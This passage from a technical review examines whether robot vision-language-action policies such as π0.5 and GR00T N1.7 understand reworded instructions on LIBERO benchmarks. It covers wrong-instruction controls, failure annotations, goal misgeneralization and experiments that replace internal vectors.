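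The original OpenVLA is an exception in their own results. It lost 49.7 points under rewording, which couldn't happen to a policy that ignored the words. An empty instruction is also an unusual input for a policy that has always received a sentence. The policy may fail only because the missing text is unfamiliar, or succeed through a default behavior that appears when there is no instruction.

*Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* uses a wrong-instruction control instead. The policy receives the training instruction for another task in the same suite, while the scene, starting state and success check still belong to the original task. If it succeeds, it didn't need the correct instruction. The paper calls its measure of reliance the language share:

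language share = (success with correct instruction − success with wrong instruction) / success with correct instruction

On LIBERO-Spatial, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 96.8% of runs with the correct instruction and 74.4% with the wrong one. Its language share is the difference divided by the success rate with the correct instruction, or 23%. The table shows this measure for three policies beside the effect of one paraphrase per run. An asterisk marks changes that remain statistically significant after correction for the twelve comparisons.

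| Policy | Suite | Correct instruction (%) | Wrong instruction (%) | Language share (%) | Change under paraphrase (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Spatial | 85.6 | 2.4 | 97 | −38.0* |
| OpenVLA | Object | 87.6 | 1.2 | 99 | −15.6* |
| OpenVLA | Goal | 76.0 | 0.0 | 100 | −36.8* |
| OpenVLA | Long | 55.0 | 0.0 | 100 | −19.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Spatial | 96.8 | 74.4 | 23 | −1.0 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Object | 98.0 | 96.4 | 2 | −1.6 |
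| OpenVLA-OFT | Goal | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100 | −10.4* |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Long | 95.0 | 87.0 | 8 | −3.0 |
| π0.5 | Spatial | 98.8 | 72.4 | 27 | −1.2 |
| π0.5 | Object | 98.0 | 32.0 | 67 | +1.0 |
| π0.5 | Goal | 97.2 | 0.0 | 100 | −7.2* |
| π0.5 | Long | 95.0 | 58.0 | 39 | −4.0 |

Much of the pattern comes from how LIBERO pairs tasks with scenes. LIBERO-Goal has a single scene, so only the instruction identifies the task, and every policy scored zero when given the wrong instruction. In LIBERO-Object, the scene itself identifies the task, and OpenVLA-OFT usually fetched the right item even when the instruction named another. The wrongly named item was missing from the table in four of the ten Object pairings, but OpenVLA-OFT still scored 96.0% on the other six, where it was present. In LIBERO-Long, the scene never allowed the wrong task, so the score shows only whether a policy does the usual task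 when given an impossible instruction.

The LIBERO-Plus conclusion therefore holds for OpenVLA-OFT on the Object suite but not on the Goal suite. It does not hold for the original OpenVLA on any of the four suites, although both policies come from the same underlying model and the same demonstrations. OpenVLA-OFT also receives wrist-camera images and readings of the robot's own position, which may explain why it depends less on language.

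Tests with empty and wrong instructions also give different results for OpenVLA-OFT on LIBERO-Long. Fei and colleagues found that performance dropped significantly with an empty instruction, but the policy still succeeded 87.0% of the time with a wrong one. If the two setups are comparable, a missing instruction did more harm than a misleading one, and the empty-instruction test partly measures how a policy handles unusual input.

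Paraphrases caused a significant loss only where the language share was at least 97%. This is partly arithmetic, because a paraphrase that does no more harm than another task's instruction can't lower the success rate by more than the gap between correct and wrong instructions. That gap is only 1.6 points for OpenVLA-OFT on the Object suite, so the small loss there isn't evidence that the policy understands paraphrases.

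Even when a high share of success depends on the instruction, policies differ greatly in how well they handle rewording. On LIBERO-Goal, paraphrases removed 48% of the instruction-dependent success for OpenVLA, but only 10% for OpenVLA-OFT and 7% for π0.5. The two stronger policies used the instruction and followed most of the rewordings. However, the paraphrases kept every reference to an object, so a policy that relied only on object names could have done equally well.

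The language share is an upper bound on how much a policy needs the instruction, because a wrong instruction may mislead a policy that would have succeeded without one. The share also can't distinguish reading for meaning from matching words, since a policy that worked like the ten-row table described earlier would have a language share of 100% on LIBERO-Goal. A high share is therefore evidence against a scene-keyed target but doesn't rule out a wording-keyed one.

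### Collapse and indifference in LIBERO-PRO

Later papers cite LIBERO-PRO for opposite findings. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* cites it as showing that performance collapses under minimal rewording, while Watts and Cui cite it as showing that success rates hold up under paraphrased and even nonsense instructions. Zhou and colleagues gave some basis for both readings. Their introduction describes "severe sensitivity" to minimal paraphrasing, but their results section reports apparent stability under changed instructions and attributes it to overfitting.

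Their evidence on nonsense instructions is weaker than the citations suggest. It consists of the salad-dressing example described earlier, reported without a success rate. The task belongs to LIBERO-Object, where OpenVLA-OFT hardly needs an instruction, so the example shows little about suites where the scene doesn't identify the task.

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* also reports a fault in LIBERO-PRO's language tests. The benchmark stored each changed instruction inside a task file, but its released evaluation code took the instruction from the file's name, which still contained the original wording. Policies in the paraphrase test therefore never received a paraphrase. In the test with new tasks, they received the old instruction while the simulator checked for the new task, so a policy that obeyed its instruction would fail. The maintainers have acknowledged the fault. If Zhou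 and colleagues' own figures came from this code, they are not evidence of either robustness or sensitivity to wording.

The same paper repeated both tests with the correct instructions. Paraphrases lowered π0.5's success rate by at most 1.8 points on any suite and GR00T N1.7's by at most 4.8. With instructions for new tasks, success ranged from 11.0% to 53.0% for π0.5 and from 9.0% to 51.4% for GR00T N1.7. To check the correction, the researchers wrote a controller that read the target's name from the delivered instruction and had access to every object's exact position. It completed 90 of 100 runs on the new Object tasks, where π0.5 scored 11.0%. The new instructions were therefore reaching the controller, and most of the tasks were possible.

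The claim that these two policies collapse under paraphrase therefore doesn't hold on LIBERO-PRO, but they do fail there when the task changes. Their indifference to nonsense instructions has been observed on only one task.

This doesn't make π0.5 robust to rewording in general. On LIBERO-Goal, it lost 1.8 points under LIBERO-PRO's corrected paraphrases and 7.2 under paraphrases that kept every object reference. It lost 26.6 points under LIBERO-Para, which also changes object names. These figures come from separate evaluations, but they differ enough to suggest that a success rate under paraphrase means little without a description of the paraphrases.

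A software fault can also make a policy look weak. In the evaluation with the wrong-instruction control, OpenVLA first scored 30.0% on LIBERO-Spatial, against a published 84.7%, with no error message. The cause was a modified software library that let the model attend to later words when it processed earlier ones. With the standard library, OpenVLA scored 85.6%. Experimenters should therefore reproduce the canonical success rate and log the exact sentence that reaches the policy before testing any rewording.

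### A minimum design

An adequate test needs at least four instructions in the same scene: the canonical instruction, a paraphrase, a counterfactual instruction and nonsense. A person should check that the paraphrase matches both the original sentence and the scene. The counterfactual should use another task's canonical wording, so that its words are familiar. The experimenter should then score both that task and the original one. The wrong-instruction control measured success only on the original task, so the zeros on LIBERO-Goal don't show whether the policies followed the instruction they were given.

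Experimenters need to test nonsense instructions as well as counterfactual ones, because a counterfactual instruction can pull a policy towards another task, while nonsense removes the information about which task to do. In a scene with several trained tasks, they should average the nonsense results over all of them, since a policy that always does the same thing could succeed at one.

A test should run each instruction from the same starting positions and include several paraphrases and tasks. In the OpenVLA experiment on LIBERO-Spatial, paraphrases left success at 84% on one task but cut it from 100% to 32% on another. Very small differences may be noise. Two runs of the same OpenVLA-OFT configuration over the same 500 starting states had different outcomes on 4% of them, so the smallest reliably detectable difference is 2.6 points.

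The table assumes that the policy succeeds with the canonical instruction.

| Checked paraphrase | Counterfactual instruction | Nonsense | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | New task | Failure on the original task | The policy uses the instruction and tolerates this rewording, perhaps by relying on words that the paraphrase kept |
| Success | Original task | Original task | The policy doesn't need the instruction, so success with the paraphrase says nothing about understanding |
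| Success | New task | Original task | The policy uses familiar instructions but may fall back on the scene's usual task when it can't use the words |
| Failure | New task | Failure on the original task | The policy is sensitive to this wording, and breakdown, misreading, bad execution and a wording-keyed target all remain possible |
| Failure | New task | Original task | The paraphrase does worse than no information, so its words probably misdirect or disrupt the policy |
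| Failure | Neither task | Failure on the original task | The new task may be too hard in this scene, so the test needs a counterfactual that the policy can perform |

A policy that falls back on the scene's usual task when it doesn't understand an instruction is especially easy to misjudge. Its language share is high because a familiar wrong instruction leads it away from the original task, and it succeeds with paraphrases even if it understands none of them. π0.5 may be such a policy on LIBERO-Object, where its language share was 67% and paraphrases did not measurably lower its success rate. A nonsense instruction would test this. If π0.5 still fetched the right item, its success with paraphrases could come from the scene alone.

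## What does a robot do when it fails to follow a changed instruction?

π0.5 often fetches the right item on LIBERO-Object even without a usable instruction. Jiang and colleagues replaced its instructions with sentences assembled at random, along the lines of "find the rusty volcano and bring it to the lamp". It still put the scene's usual item in the basket in 64.9% of runs, compared with 98.2% under the original instruction. On LIBERO-Goal, where the scene gives no clue to the task, random sentences cut its success to 11.7%. On the Object suite, much of its success with paraphrases could therefore come from the scene alone.

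These figures count only successes at the original task. Someone has to watch the other runs to find out whether the arm competently carries out a different task.

### Looking up the nearest trained instruction

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* contrasts two idealized policies. Write s for what the robot observes, ℓ for the instruction and a for the action. A grounded policy works out what the instruction refers to, r(ℓ), locates it in the current scene with a function g, and acts on the result:

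π_ground(a | s, ℓ) = π(a | g(s, r(ℓ)))

A lookup policy instead finds the training instruction closest to the one it received and produces the movement that went with it:

π_lookup(a | s, ℓ) = π(a | k(ℓ)), where k(ℓ) = argmin_j d(f(ℓ), f(ℓ_j))

Here ℓ_j is the j-th training instruction, f turns a sentence into an internal representation, and d is the distance between two representations. The key, k(ℓ), is the trained task that the policy selects.

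Training on the LIBERO demonstrations does little to favor the first policy over the second. Conditional entropy, H(T | x), measures how much uncertainty about the task T remains once x is known. In the training data, each instruction ℓ goes with one task, so H(T | ℓ) is close to zero. Outside the Goal suite, each scene s also goes with one task, so H(T | s) is close to zero too.

The training objective doesn't distinguish between the two policies either. π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 learn by flow matching, in which a network learns to turn random noise a₀ into a demonstrated action a by predicting the difference a − a₀ from points between them. The best prediction is the average of a − a₀ given the network's inputs. If the key almost determines the demonstrated movement, this average barely changes when the key replaces the scene and the instruction as input. A lookup policy can then come close to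 the lowest possible training error, needing the scene only for fine adjustments.

Two indicators describe any change to the input. Δk is 1 if the change alters the key, and Δa is 1 if it alters the action needed for success.

| Δk | Δa | Example | Lookup policy | Grounded policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | A mild paraphrase | Original task, so success | Success |
| 0 | 1 | The same instruction after two objects have swapped places | Original behaviour, so failure | Success |
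| 1 | 1 | An instruction for a new task | Another trained task, so failure unless it is the one requested | Success |
| 1 | 0 | A paraphrase closest to another task's instruction | Another trained task, so failure | Success |

*When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* classifies the first three combinations, but its row for paraphrases includes only those that keep the key. The last combination is the one that matters for wording sensitivity. For example, a lookup policy told to "switch on the hot plate" might match the sentence to "put the bowl on the plate" and then place the bowl correctly.

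The model doesn't specify what f compares, so it can't show whether such a policy reads an instruction for its meaning. If f compares words, the policy's target is tied to the instruction's wording. If f compares meanings, the policy reads the instruction for its meaning but can respond only with a task it already knows.

### What 381 runs looked like

To see how real failures compare with this model, the researchers changed instructions or scenes in all four LIBERO suites and had an annotator label 381 runs of π0.5. On Goal, they changed the verb, the object, the destination or several of these together, and cut a few instructions short. On Spatial, they changed the object, the description of its location or the destination. On Long, they replaced one of two objects, the destination or the entire instruction. On Object, they moved things around but kept the instruction the same.

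The annotator compared each run with the original task, the changed task and the other trained tasks, then labeled it as the original task, the changed task, another trained task, a mixture of tasks, or collapse, meaning no coherent movement. For the original and changed tasks, the annotator also distinguished clear from approximate execution, but the table combines the two.

| Suite | Runs | Original task | Another trained task | Mixture | Changed task | Collapse |
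|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | 120 | 55 | 44 | 0 | 15 | 6 |
| Long | 72 | 56 | 2 | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Object | 69 | 34 | 6 | 0 | 28 | 1 |
| Spatial | 120 | 55 | 7 | 0 | 51 | 7 |
| All | 381 | 200 | 59 | 5 | 101 | 16 |

In 69% of runs, π0.5 did the original task, another trained task or a mixture, which the researchers call retrieval-like behaviour. It followed or nearly followed the changed instruction in 27% and collapsed in 4%, so collapse explains few of its failures on these changes.

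The 27% probably overstates how well π0.5 adapts. Of those 101 runs, 72 came from moving the target by 10 cm or rewording the bowl's location, and the familiar behaviour could still be right after either change. In the other conditions, 87% of the 291 runs were retrieval-like and only 10% followed the change. GR00T N1.7 did no better on the full set, where 73% of its runs were retrieval-like, 14% followed or nearly followed the change, and 13% collapsed. Most of its collapses were on Goal, where it followed the change in less than 1% of runs.

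The labels depend on human judgement, so a second annotator independently labelled 117 of the π0.5 runs. The two annotators agreed on whether the behaviour was retrieval-like in 91% of these runs (Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.78, where 1 is perfect). They agreed on the seven detailed labels in 74% (κ = 0.61). In 87 of 99 Goal runs checked automatically, the closest training demonstration belonged to the task the annotator had named. The overall pattern is therefore more reliable than the counts for individual labels.

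π0.5 switched to another trained task in 44 of 120 Goal runs but only 15 of 261 runs on the other suites. When several parts of a Goal instruction changed at once, it switched in 21 of 30 runs. A policy that ignored the words would have stayed with one task. On Spatial, however, π0.5 kept to the original placement in all 30 runs where the instruction named a new destination. The words seem to select the task when a scene goes with several trained tasks, while the scene has more influence when it usually goes with one.

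Another result on Goal fits the lookup model. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the names of objects with random nouns, π0.5 still succeeded at the original task in 81.5% of runs. They left "stove", "wine" and phrases such as "open the middle" and "on top of" unchanged, so a lookup policy could still tell all ten instructions apart and find the right task. But a person told to "open the middle volcano of the clock" might also guess that the speaker meant the middle drawer, so the result doesn't show that π0.5 ignores meaning.

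### Steering towards the wrong object

A policy could produce retrieval-like behaviour by replaying a recorded movement, in which case "goal" would be too strong a word for the result. The runs on LIBERO-Object test this. When the researchers moved the target by 10 cm, π0.5 followed it in 25 of 30 runs. When they swapped the target with another object, π0.5 went for whatever was now in the usual place in 25 of 30 runs.

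They then combined the two changes in nine runs, putting a different object in the target's usual place and shifting it by 10 cm, without changing the instruction. In all nine, π0.5 picked up the wrong object at its shifted position. If π0.5 had been replaying a fixed motion, it would have gone to the original spot, so it must have used the camera images to steer.

The policy therefore differs from the replay device in the earlier toy calculation. It is better described as picking up whatever lies near a familiar place. It is less clear whether that amounts to a goal, because the rule "steer towards the nearest object to this spot" predicts all nine runs as well as a goal does, and a 10 cm shift is too small to show how far the policy would pursue an object. Starting the arm somewhere else, or moving the object much further, would be a stronger test.

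These runs also show that π0.5 can pick the wrong object even when the wording is familiar. After objects or destinations swapped places, it succeeded in only 9.4% to 46.6% of runs across the four suites, and GR00T N1.7 succeeded in 0.0% to 2.2%. The instructions were still canonical, so difficulty with new phrases can't explain these failures.

### Asking for another object on the table

Jiang and colleagues kept each LIBERO-Object scene fixed and changed the object named in the instruction. For example, they replaced "ketchup" in "pick up the ketchup and place it in the basket" with the name of another item on the table. Each scene had five alternatives, all visible and within reach, and the training data included every object. The robot still had to pick something up and put it in the basket.

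They tested π0.5, GR00T N1.7 and two world-action models, FastWAM and LingBot-VA, which learn to predict future video frames as well as actions. They also tested π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 on real robots in six scenes. For each run, they recorded whether the policy made a committed attempt at an object and whether it finished the task with that object.

| Setting | Policy | Attempted requested object (%) | Finished with requested object (%) | Attempted original object (%) | Finished with original object (%) |
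|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0 | 11.5 | 86.5 | 69.5 |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 96.5 | 90.9 |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5 | 0.0 | 98.3 | 95.0 |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8 | 1.3 | 96.3 | 84.4 |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8 | 5.8 | 80.8 | 74.2 |
| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 94.2 | 90.8 |

In simulation, the robot went to the original object in 86.5% to 98.3% of attempts. Real robots behaved similarly, so the simulator alone doesn't explain the preference.

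The size of the effect is less certain for π0.5. It finished the original task in 69.5% of these runs, but in only 32.0% of the Object runs with the wrong-instruction control. The two evaluations used different methods to choose the wrong instructions and may have used differently trained versions of the policy, but neither set of results explains the gap.

The policy may also have been going for the original object's usual place rather than the object itself. In this experiment the object stayed in that place, so the two looked the same. The swap tests separated them, and π0.5 mostly went for the place. Asking for the milk after swapping it with the ketchup would therefore be a poor test of understanding, because the policy could get the milk by going to the ketchup's usual position.

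Models failed in similar ways on two other benchmarks that give feasible alternative instructions in fixed scenes. LIBERO-CF, which Fang and colleagues introduced in *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026), uses existing LIBERO layouts. *LangGap* (Hou and Zhao, 2026) varies the meaning of an instruction along four dimensions, including which object to grasp. Fang and colleagues attribute the familiar behaviour to visual shortcuts. This explanation fits the preference for the original object, but it can't fully explain the 44 Goal runs in which π0.5 switched to another task, because every Goal task starts from the same scene.

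### Is this goal misgeneralization?

Target replacement is a better test case for the definition by Shah and colleagues than the hot-plate example. Good performance in training is easy to establish, since the four policies succeeded in 98.2% to 100% of LIBERO-Object runs with the original instructions. When the instruction named a different object, the same policies, with no further training, did the requested task in at most 11.5% of runs.

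The policies could also still pick up an object and put it in a basket, which takes skill. FastWAM finished the original task in 95.0% of runs and GR00T N1.7 in 90.9%, close to their normal scores. Their behaviour is therefore consistent with a goal other than the user's. π0.5 fits this pattern less well because it finished the original task in only 69.5% of runs, although it attempted to pick up the original object much more often than that.

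The hardest condition to check is whether the policies could do the intended task. Each object's name was familiar from another task's canonical instruction, so the policies didn't have to interpret a new phrase, as they would with "hot plate". But they may have learned "milk" only as part of a sentence that goes with one scene and one place. If so, they couldn't find the milk anywhere else, even though they could grasp it.

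π0.5 provides some evidence of the required ability. In simulation, it attempted the requested object in 13.0% of runs and finished the task in 11.5%, so once it chose that object it succeeded almost nine times out of ten. These may have been the easier objects or positions, but at least some of the requested tasks were within its abilities. FastWAM attempted the requested object in 0.5% of runs and never finished, which says almost nothing about whether it could have.

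π0.5 therefore has the strongest evidence of capability but the weakest evidence of a consistent alternative goal, while FastWAM has the weakest evidence of capability and the strongest evidence of such a goal. Goal misgeneralization is a reasonable description of at least some of π0.5's failures. Applying Shah and colleagues' definition to the other policies would still require evidence that a little tuning would bring out the requested behaviour. Langosco and colleagues' definition doesn't require that evidence, but it does require that modelling the policy as pursuing a goal predict its runs better than modelling it as a device that steers towards the usual place.

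### What paraphrase failures show

Most of the changed instructions so far asked for a different task. A policy that keeps to the scene's usual task succeeds on a true paraphrase, so these failures don't predict wording sensitivity.

Kim and colleagues examined failures under actual paraphrases on LIBERO-Para. For each task, they averaged the gripper's paths in successful runs to get a reference path. They measured each failed run's distance from it with dynamic time warping, a method that aligns two paths even when one is slower than the other. They called a failure "near" if it was no farther from the reference path than the most distant successful run, and "far" otherwise.

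Across the seven policies, 79.5% to 95.5% of failures were far from the reference path. π0.5 failed near the path in 2.4% of runs and far from it in 26.2%. The share of far failures was lowest for a version of π0.5 whose vision-language part stayed frozen during fine-tuning. That version failed near the path in 12.5% of runs and far from it in 48.4%.

Kim and colleagues interpret near failures as errors in execution and far failures as errors in identifying the task. In support, they report that renaming the object in the instruction lowered success by 19.8 to 51.0 points, even though many of the new names were common synonyms. They infer that the policies failed to connect the new name to the object and planned movements towards the wrong target.

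The distances aren't enough to support that inference. When a run is far from the correct path, the arm may have carried out another trained task, but it may also have stalled or wandered. All three would count as failures to identify the task, although only in the first does the robot competently pursue something else. The measure compares each run only with the task the user requested, so it can't show which other task, if any, the policy pursued.

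Some far failures may not involve the wrong target. An arm that reaches for the right object, misses and then drifts until time runs out could end up a long way from the reference path. In the experiment by Kurihara and Sunamoto, GR00T N1.7 came close to the correct bowl in 54 of its 81 failures with synonyms for "cabinet". That experiment used a different distance measure, so it is unclear how many of these failures would count as far. The threshold can also cause the opposite error, because a single clumsy success widens the range of paths that count as near.

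LIBERO-Para also includes indirect paraphrases, which are questions such as "Is the stove heating up?" and hints such as "The stove is still off". On average, the policies succeeded on only about 48% of each type. Fifteen people checked a sample of 205 paraphrases from the whole benchmark, and a majority accepted 204 as requests for the same behaviour. Their disagreements were mostly about indirect forms. A policy that leaves the arm still when asked whether the stove is heating up may have misunderstood the speaker's purpose, but it hasn't confused the stove with something else.

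A better analysis would compare each failed run with the reference paths of all ten LIBERO-Goal tasks. The paths are comparable because the tasks start from the same scene. A similar automatic check on π0.5's Goal runs usually agreed with a human annotator. The analysis would need an option for runs that resemble none of the tasks, because every run will be closest to some task. It should also record which object the gripper grasps and where that object ends up, since putting the bowl on the stove and on the plate begin in much the same way. If most far failures matched another trained task, misreading or a wording-keyed target would explain them better than breakdown. If most matched none, the lookup model would poorly explain why paraphrases fail.

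## Can a policy choose the right object and still fail the task?

A robot told to move the bowl on the cabinet to a plate may grip the right bowl but drop it on the way. Dropping the right bowl and fetching the wrong one both count as failures in a success rate, but only fetching the wrong one suggests a wrong goal. Reaching the right bowl suggests that the policy understood at least some of the instruction, unless it got there by luck or habit.

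Guo, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *RoboFollow* that a success rate can also be too high, because it may reward a policy for reaching the right final state through the wrong intermediate steps. Their benchmark therefore scores intent (whether the policy attempts what the instruction specifies) separately from execution (whether it physically completes each step).

Robots also make handling errors when the wording is familiar. *Leap-VLA* (2026) describes a policy that let a bottle slip and fall under the original instruction, but tended to revert to its trained task when the instruction changed. A robot's failure to complete a task is evidence about wording only if the same movement succeeds under the original instruction.

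### Intention without alternatives

*From Intention to Execution* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured object choice and task completion separately on 50 simulated tasks, such as putting a carrot on a plate. The study counted a run's intention as correct if the gripper came within 5 cm of the correct object at any moment. It also recorded whether the robot grasped the object and whether it completed the task. Each policy attempted each task from 24 starting configurations, with three random seeds.

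Some of their tasks changed only the language, either by replacing common verbs with rarer or more complex wording or by describing an object by its appearance, such as "a purple object" for an eggplant. The table gives percentages before and after each change. They trained the π0 policies on BridgeV2, a set of robot demonstrations.

| Policy | Intention, new verb | Success, new verb | Intention, object described | Success, object described |
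|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, BridgeV2 as its only robot data | 100 → 99.3 | 68.1 → 58.0 | 100 → 99.0 | 79.9 → 61.5 |
| π0, pretrained on other robots, then fine-tuned | 99.0 → 88.9 | 47.6 → 38.5 | 99.0 → 95.5 | 59.8 → 43.1 |
| Fine-tuned π0 with paraphrases added | 98.6 → 98.6 | 56.6 → 45.1 | 98.6 → 90.6 | 70.5 → 41.3 |
| Magma | 96.5 → 90.6 | 29.2 → 27.1 | 98.0 → 91.7 | 35.1 → 25.0 |
| SpatialVLA | 100 → 52.1 | 39.6 → 29.2 | 100 → 70.8 | 43.8 → 39.6 |

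The first π0 policy almost always approached the right object after the instructions were reworded, yet its success fell by 10.1 points with new verbs and 18.4 with descriptions. Adding paraphrases to the fine-tuning data restored intention under new verbs, but success still fell. SpatialVLA, by contrast, chose the right object much less often with new verbs, which cut its intention score by almost half.

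High intention scores are also weak evidence of understanding, because the original scenes contain only the object to be moved and its destination, so a policy can head for the right object without using the instruction. Fang and colleagues also replaced object names with commonsense descriptions, such as "rabbit's favorite vegetables" for the carrot. With these descriptions, the four kinds of VLA policy (leaving out the version with added paraphrases) scored 87.1% to 93.7% on intention and 17.5% to 41.3% on success. When the scene also contained distracting objects, intention fell to between 38.9% and 55.6%. With distractors and ordinary instructions, it was 61.8% to 84.7%, so the distractors alone don't explain the drop.

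The scoring rule also affects which choices count as correct. If an arm only has to pass within 5 cm of the right object, it can touch the wrong one first and still get credit. *Veo-Act* (2026) uses a stricter rule that requires the robot to reach the requested object before any wrong one.

Other changes make the policy choose the wrong object more often. When Guo and colleagues swapped the positions of similar objects, π0.5's intent score fell from 99.1% to 45.5% and its execution score from 98.5% to 43.8%. The two scores fell by about the same amount, so motor errors explain little of the drop in execution.

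### Two bowls and one word

Kurihara and Sunamoto tested the released version of GR00T N1.7 for LIBERO-Spatial on two tasks set in the same scene. In both, the robot has to put a black bowl on a plate, and there is another black bowl it could pick by mistake. The target is the bowl on the stove in one task and the bowl on the wooden cabinet in the other, so only the landmark word in the instruction identifies the right bowl.

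For the stove, they tried "cooktop", "range", "cooker", "hob" and "hotplate". For the cabinet, they tried "cupboard", "dresser", "chest of drawers", "sideboard" and "bureau". None of these words appeared in the training instructions. They ran each instruction about 50 times and counted a bowl as reached if the gripper came within 10 cm of it. If the gripper came that close to both bowls, they counted only the nearer one.

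| Task and landmark wording | Runs | Reached stove bowl | Reached cabinet bowl | Finished the original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stove task: "stove" | 50 | 50 | 0 | 49 |
| Stove task: five synonyms | 250 | 237 | 3 | 225 |
| Stove task: three nonce words | 150 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Stove task: "wooden cabinet" | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Stove task: "sideboard" | 50 | 0 | 41 | 0 |
| Stove task: no landmark phrase | 50 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
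| Cabinet task: "wooden cabinet" | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Cabinet task: five synonyms | 250 | 0 | 223 | 169 |
| Cabinet task: three nonce words | 150 | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Cabinet task: "stove" | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Cabinet task: "hob" | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |
| Cabinet task: no landmark phrase | 50 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

In these two tasks, the choice of bowl depended on what the word meant. The nonce words rule out that any noun in that position sends the arm to the usual bowl, and synonyms of the other landmark rule out that any unfamiliar but real word does so. When the cabinet task used "hob", the arm went to the stove bowl in all 50 runs, although GR00T N1.7 had never received that word in a training instruction.

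Completion was less reliable. On the cabinet task, the policy finished 67.6% of runs with synonyms, ranging from 27 to 46 of the 50 runs for each word. The gripper never reached the wrong bowl. In the failed runs, it reached the correct bowl 54 times, as already mentioned, and neither bowl 27 times. The two scores don't distinguish a missed grasp from a dropped bowl or a bowl left beside the plate.

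All 250 synonym runs on the cabinet task came within 15 cm of the cabinet bowl, including the 27 that reached neither bowl at the 10 cm threshold. Those 27 can't count as correct choices, because the gripper also came within 15 cm of that bowl in nearly half the nonce-word runs on both tasks. The arm seems to drift that way when it has no usable landmark. The stove task is therefore the better evidence that synonyms guide the choice, because the arm has to move against this drift.

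On the stove task, the policy finished 90.0% of runs with synonyms and 98% with the original word. Kurihara and Sunamoto count two rates as different only if they are at least three standard errors apart, and these two are closer than that. The exception among the synonyms was "hotplate", with which the policy finished 31 of 50 runs. In a later batch of 50 runs with "hotplate", the gripper reached the stove bowl 37 times, the cabinet bowl four times and neither bowl nine times, and the policy finished 32 runs. So most of the "hotplate" failures seem to have happened before the gripper reached the right bowl.

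The lookup model described earlier has difficulty explaining the 54 cabinet runs that reached the right bowl and still failed. A lookup policy that compared instructions by meaning would match "dresser" to the cabinet instruction and choose the correct bowl. It should then perform the trained movement as well as it does with the original wording, because it uses the sentence only to select a task. GR00T N1.7 evidently uses the word for more than that.

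A policy that chooses the right object but fails the task may have only partly understood the word, rather than understood it fully and failed to carry out the movement. A synonym may be similar enough to the trained word for the policy to choose correctly between two bowls, but not similar enough to guide the whole movement. Choosing the bowl would then require less understanding than completing the task. Kurihara and Sunamoto didn't test this possibility directly.

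The policy's language part comes from a larger vision-language model. This parent model was asked which bowl each instruction named, to check whether the synonyms were clear enough for a language model. It favoured the correct bowl in 199 of 200 cases across four tasks, although 50 of those cases could not test the synonym and 36 were correct in only one of two answer orders. The policy contains only the first 16 of the parent's 28 layers, with further training, so it may handle the words less well. The parent's answers also didn't predict which synonyms would cause failures.

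### Replacing the word inside the policy

Kurihara and Sunamoto then changed the policy's internal signals while it ran. GR00T N1.7's vision-language model converts the camera images and instruction into vectors (lists of numbers), one for each small part of an image and each piece of a word. A connector mixes these vectors, and an action generator uses the result to produce movements.

The model processes the images before the instruction, and each vector can depend only on what came earlier. So before the connector, changing the landmark word affects only the vectors for that word and whatever follows it. After the connector, the change can affect every vector.

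One experiment kept the original instruction but replaced its landmark vectors with those for the other landmark. Making this swap before the connector sent the arm to the other bowl in all 50 runs of each task. Replacing every vector there except the landmark's never did. At that stage, the landmark's vectors were enough to determine which bowl the arm went to.

After the connector, replacing only the landmark vectors sent the arm to the other bowl in none of the 50 stove runs and one of the 50 cabinet runs. Replacing only the image vectors did so in six stove runs and one cabinet run, and replacing only the vectors for the rest of the instruction never did. But replacing any two of these three groups did so in 41 to 50 runs out of 50, because the information that determined the choice had by then spread across the groups.

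Another experiment took the five synonyms with the lowest completion rates ("hotplate" and four cabinet words) and replaced their vectors with those of the corresponding original word. Making this replacement before the connector raised the number of completed runs from 158 to 244 out of 250. Replacing the same number of vectors elsewhere did not measurably improve completion. The policy could still perform the movement in nearly every run when it received the vectors for a familiar landmark word.

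The same replacement after the connector raised completion to only 217 runs. In a separate batch, replacing everything except the landmark vectors after the connector raised completion from 149 runs to 246. A failure caused by one word could therefore be corrected without changing the vectors at that word's position, because the connector had already spread the word's influence to other positions.

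They also masked the landmark's position after the connector so that the action generator couldn't read it. With the same five synonyms, completed runs fell from 154 to 98 out of 250. With the original words, they stayed at 49 out of 50 on the stove task and fell from 49 to 47 on the cabinet task. The action generator still relied on that position when the word was unfamiliar, although replacing the contents of that position rarely changed the choice.

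A single masking test can understate how much a policy depends on its instruction. The policy still completed 45 of 50 stove runs with the original instruction when every instruction word after the connector was masked. But the same mask cut completed cabinet runs from 50 to 21, and deleting the landmark phrase from the instruction cut completed stove runs to zero. The stove result under masking reflects how much information the connector had already passed to other vectors.

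Kurihara and Sunamoto suspect that the fault is in the landmark vector, since replacing it before it reaches the connector removes most failures. They do not rule out that the vector is sound and the connector mishandles unfamiliar vectors. In that case, supplying a familiar vector could also remove the failures, even though the fault was in the connector.

### Repairing the connector

Training with more varied landmark words also solved much of the problem. Kurihara and Sunamoto trained the policy further on the same demonstrations, adding "chest of drawers" for the cabinet, "hotplate" for the stove and three alternatives for "ramekin" on another task. They then tested the four cabinet synonyms left out of this training. The table shows the range over three training runs.

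| Change to the policy | Cabinet task finished with new synonyms (%) |
|---|---|
| Further training on the original instructions | 61.5–65.0 |
| Further training with varied verbs | 64.7–69.5 |
| Further training with varied landmark words | 98.5–100 |
| The same varied landmark words, training only the connector | 98.5–99.0 |
| Copying only the repaired connector into an unrepaired policy | 98.0–98.5 |
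| Copying all other repaired action weights instead | 87.5–91.0 |

Neither more training alone nor varied verbs helped. Changing the connector was enough to repair the failure, but changes elsewhere in the action part also recovered much of the loss. A failure therefore doesn't necessarily begin where a repair works.

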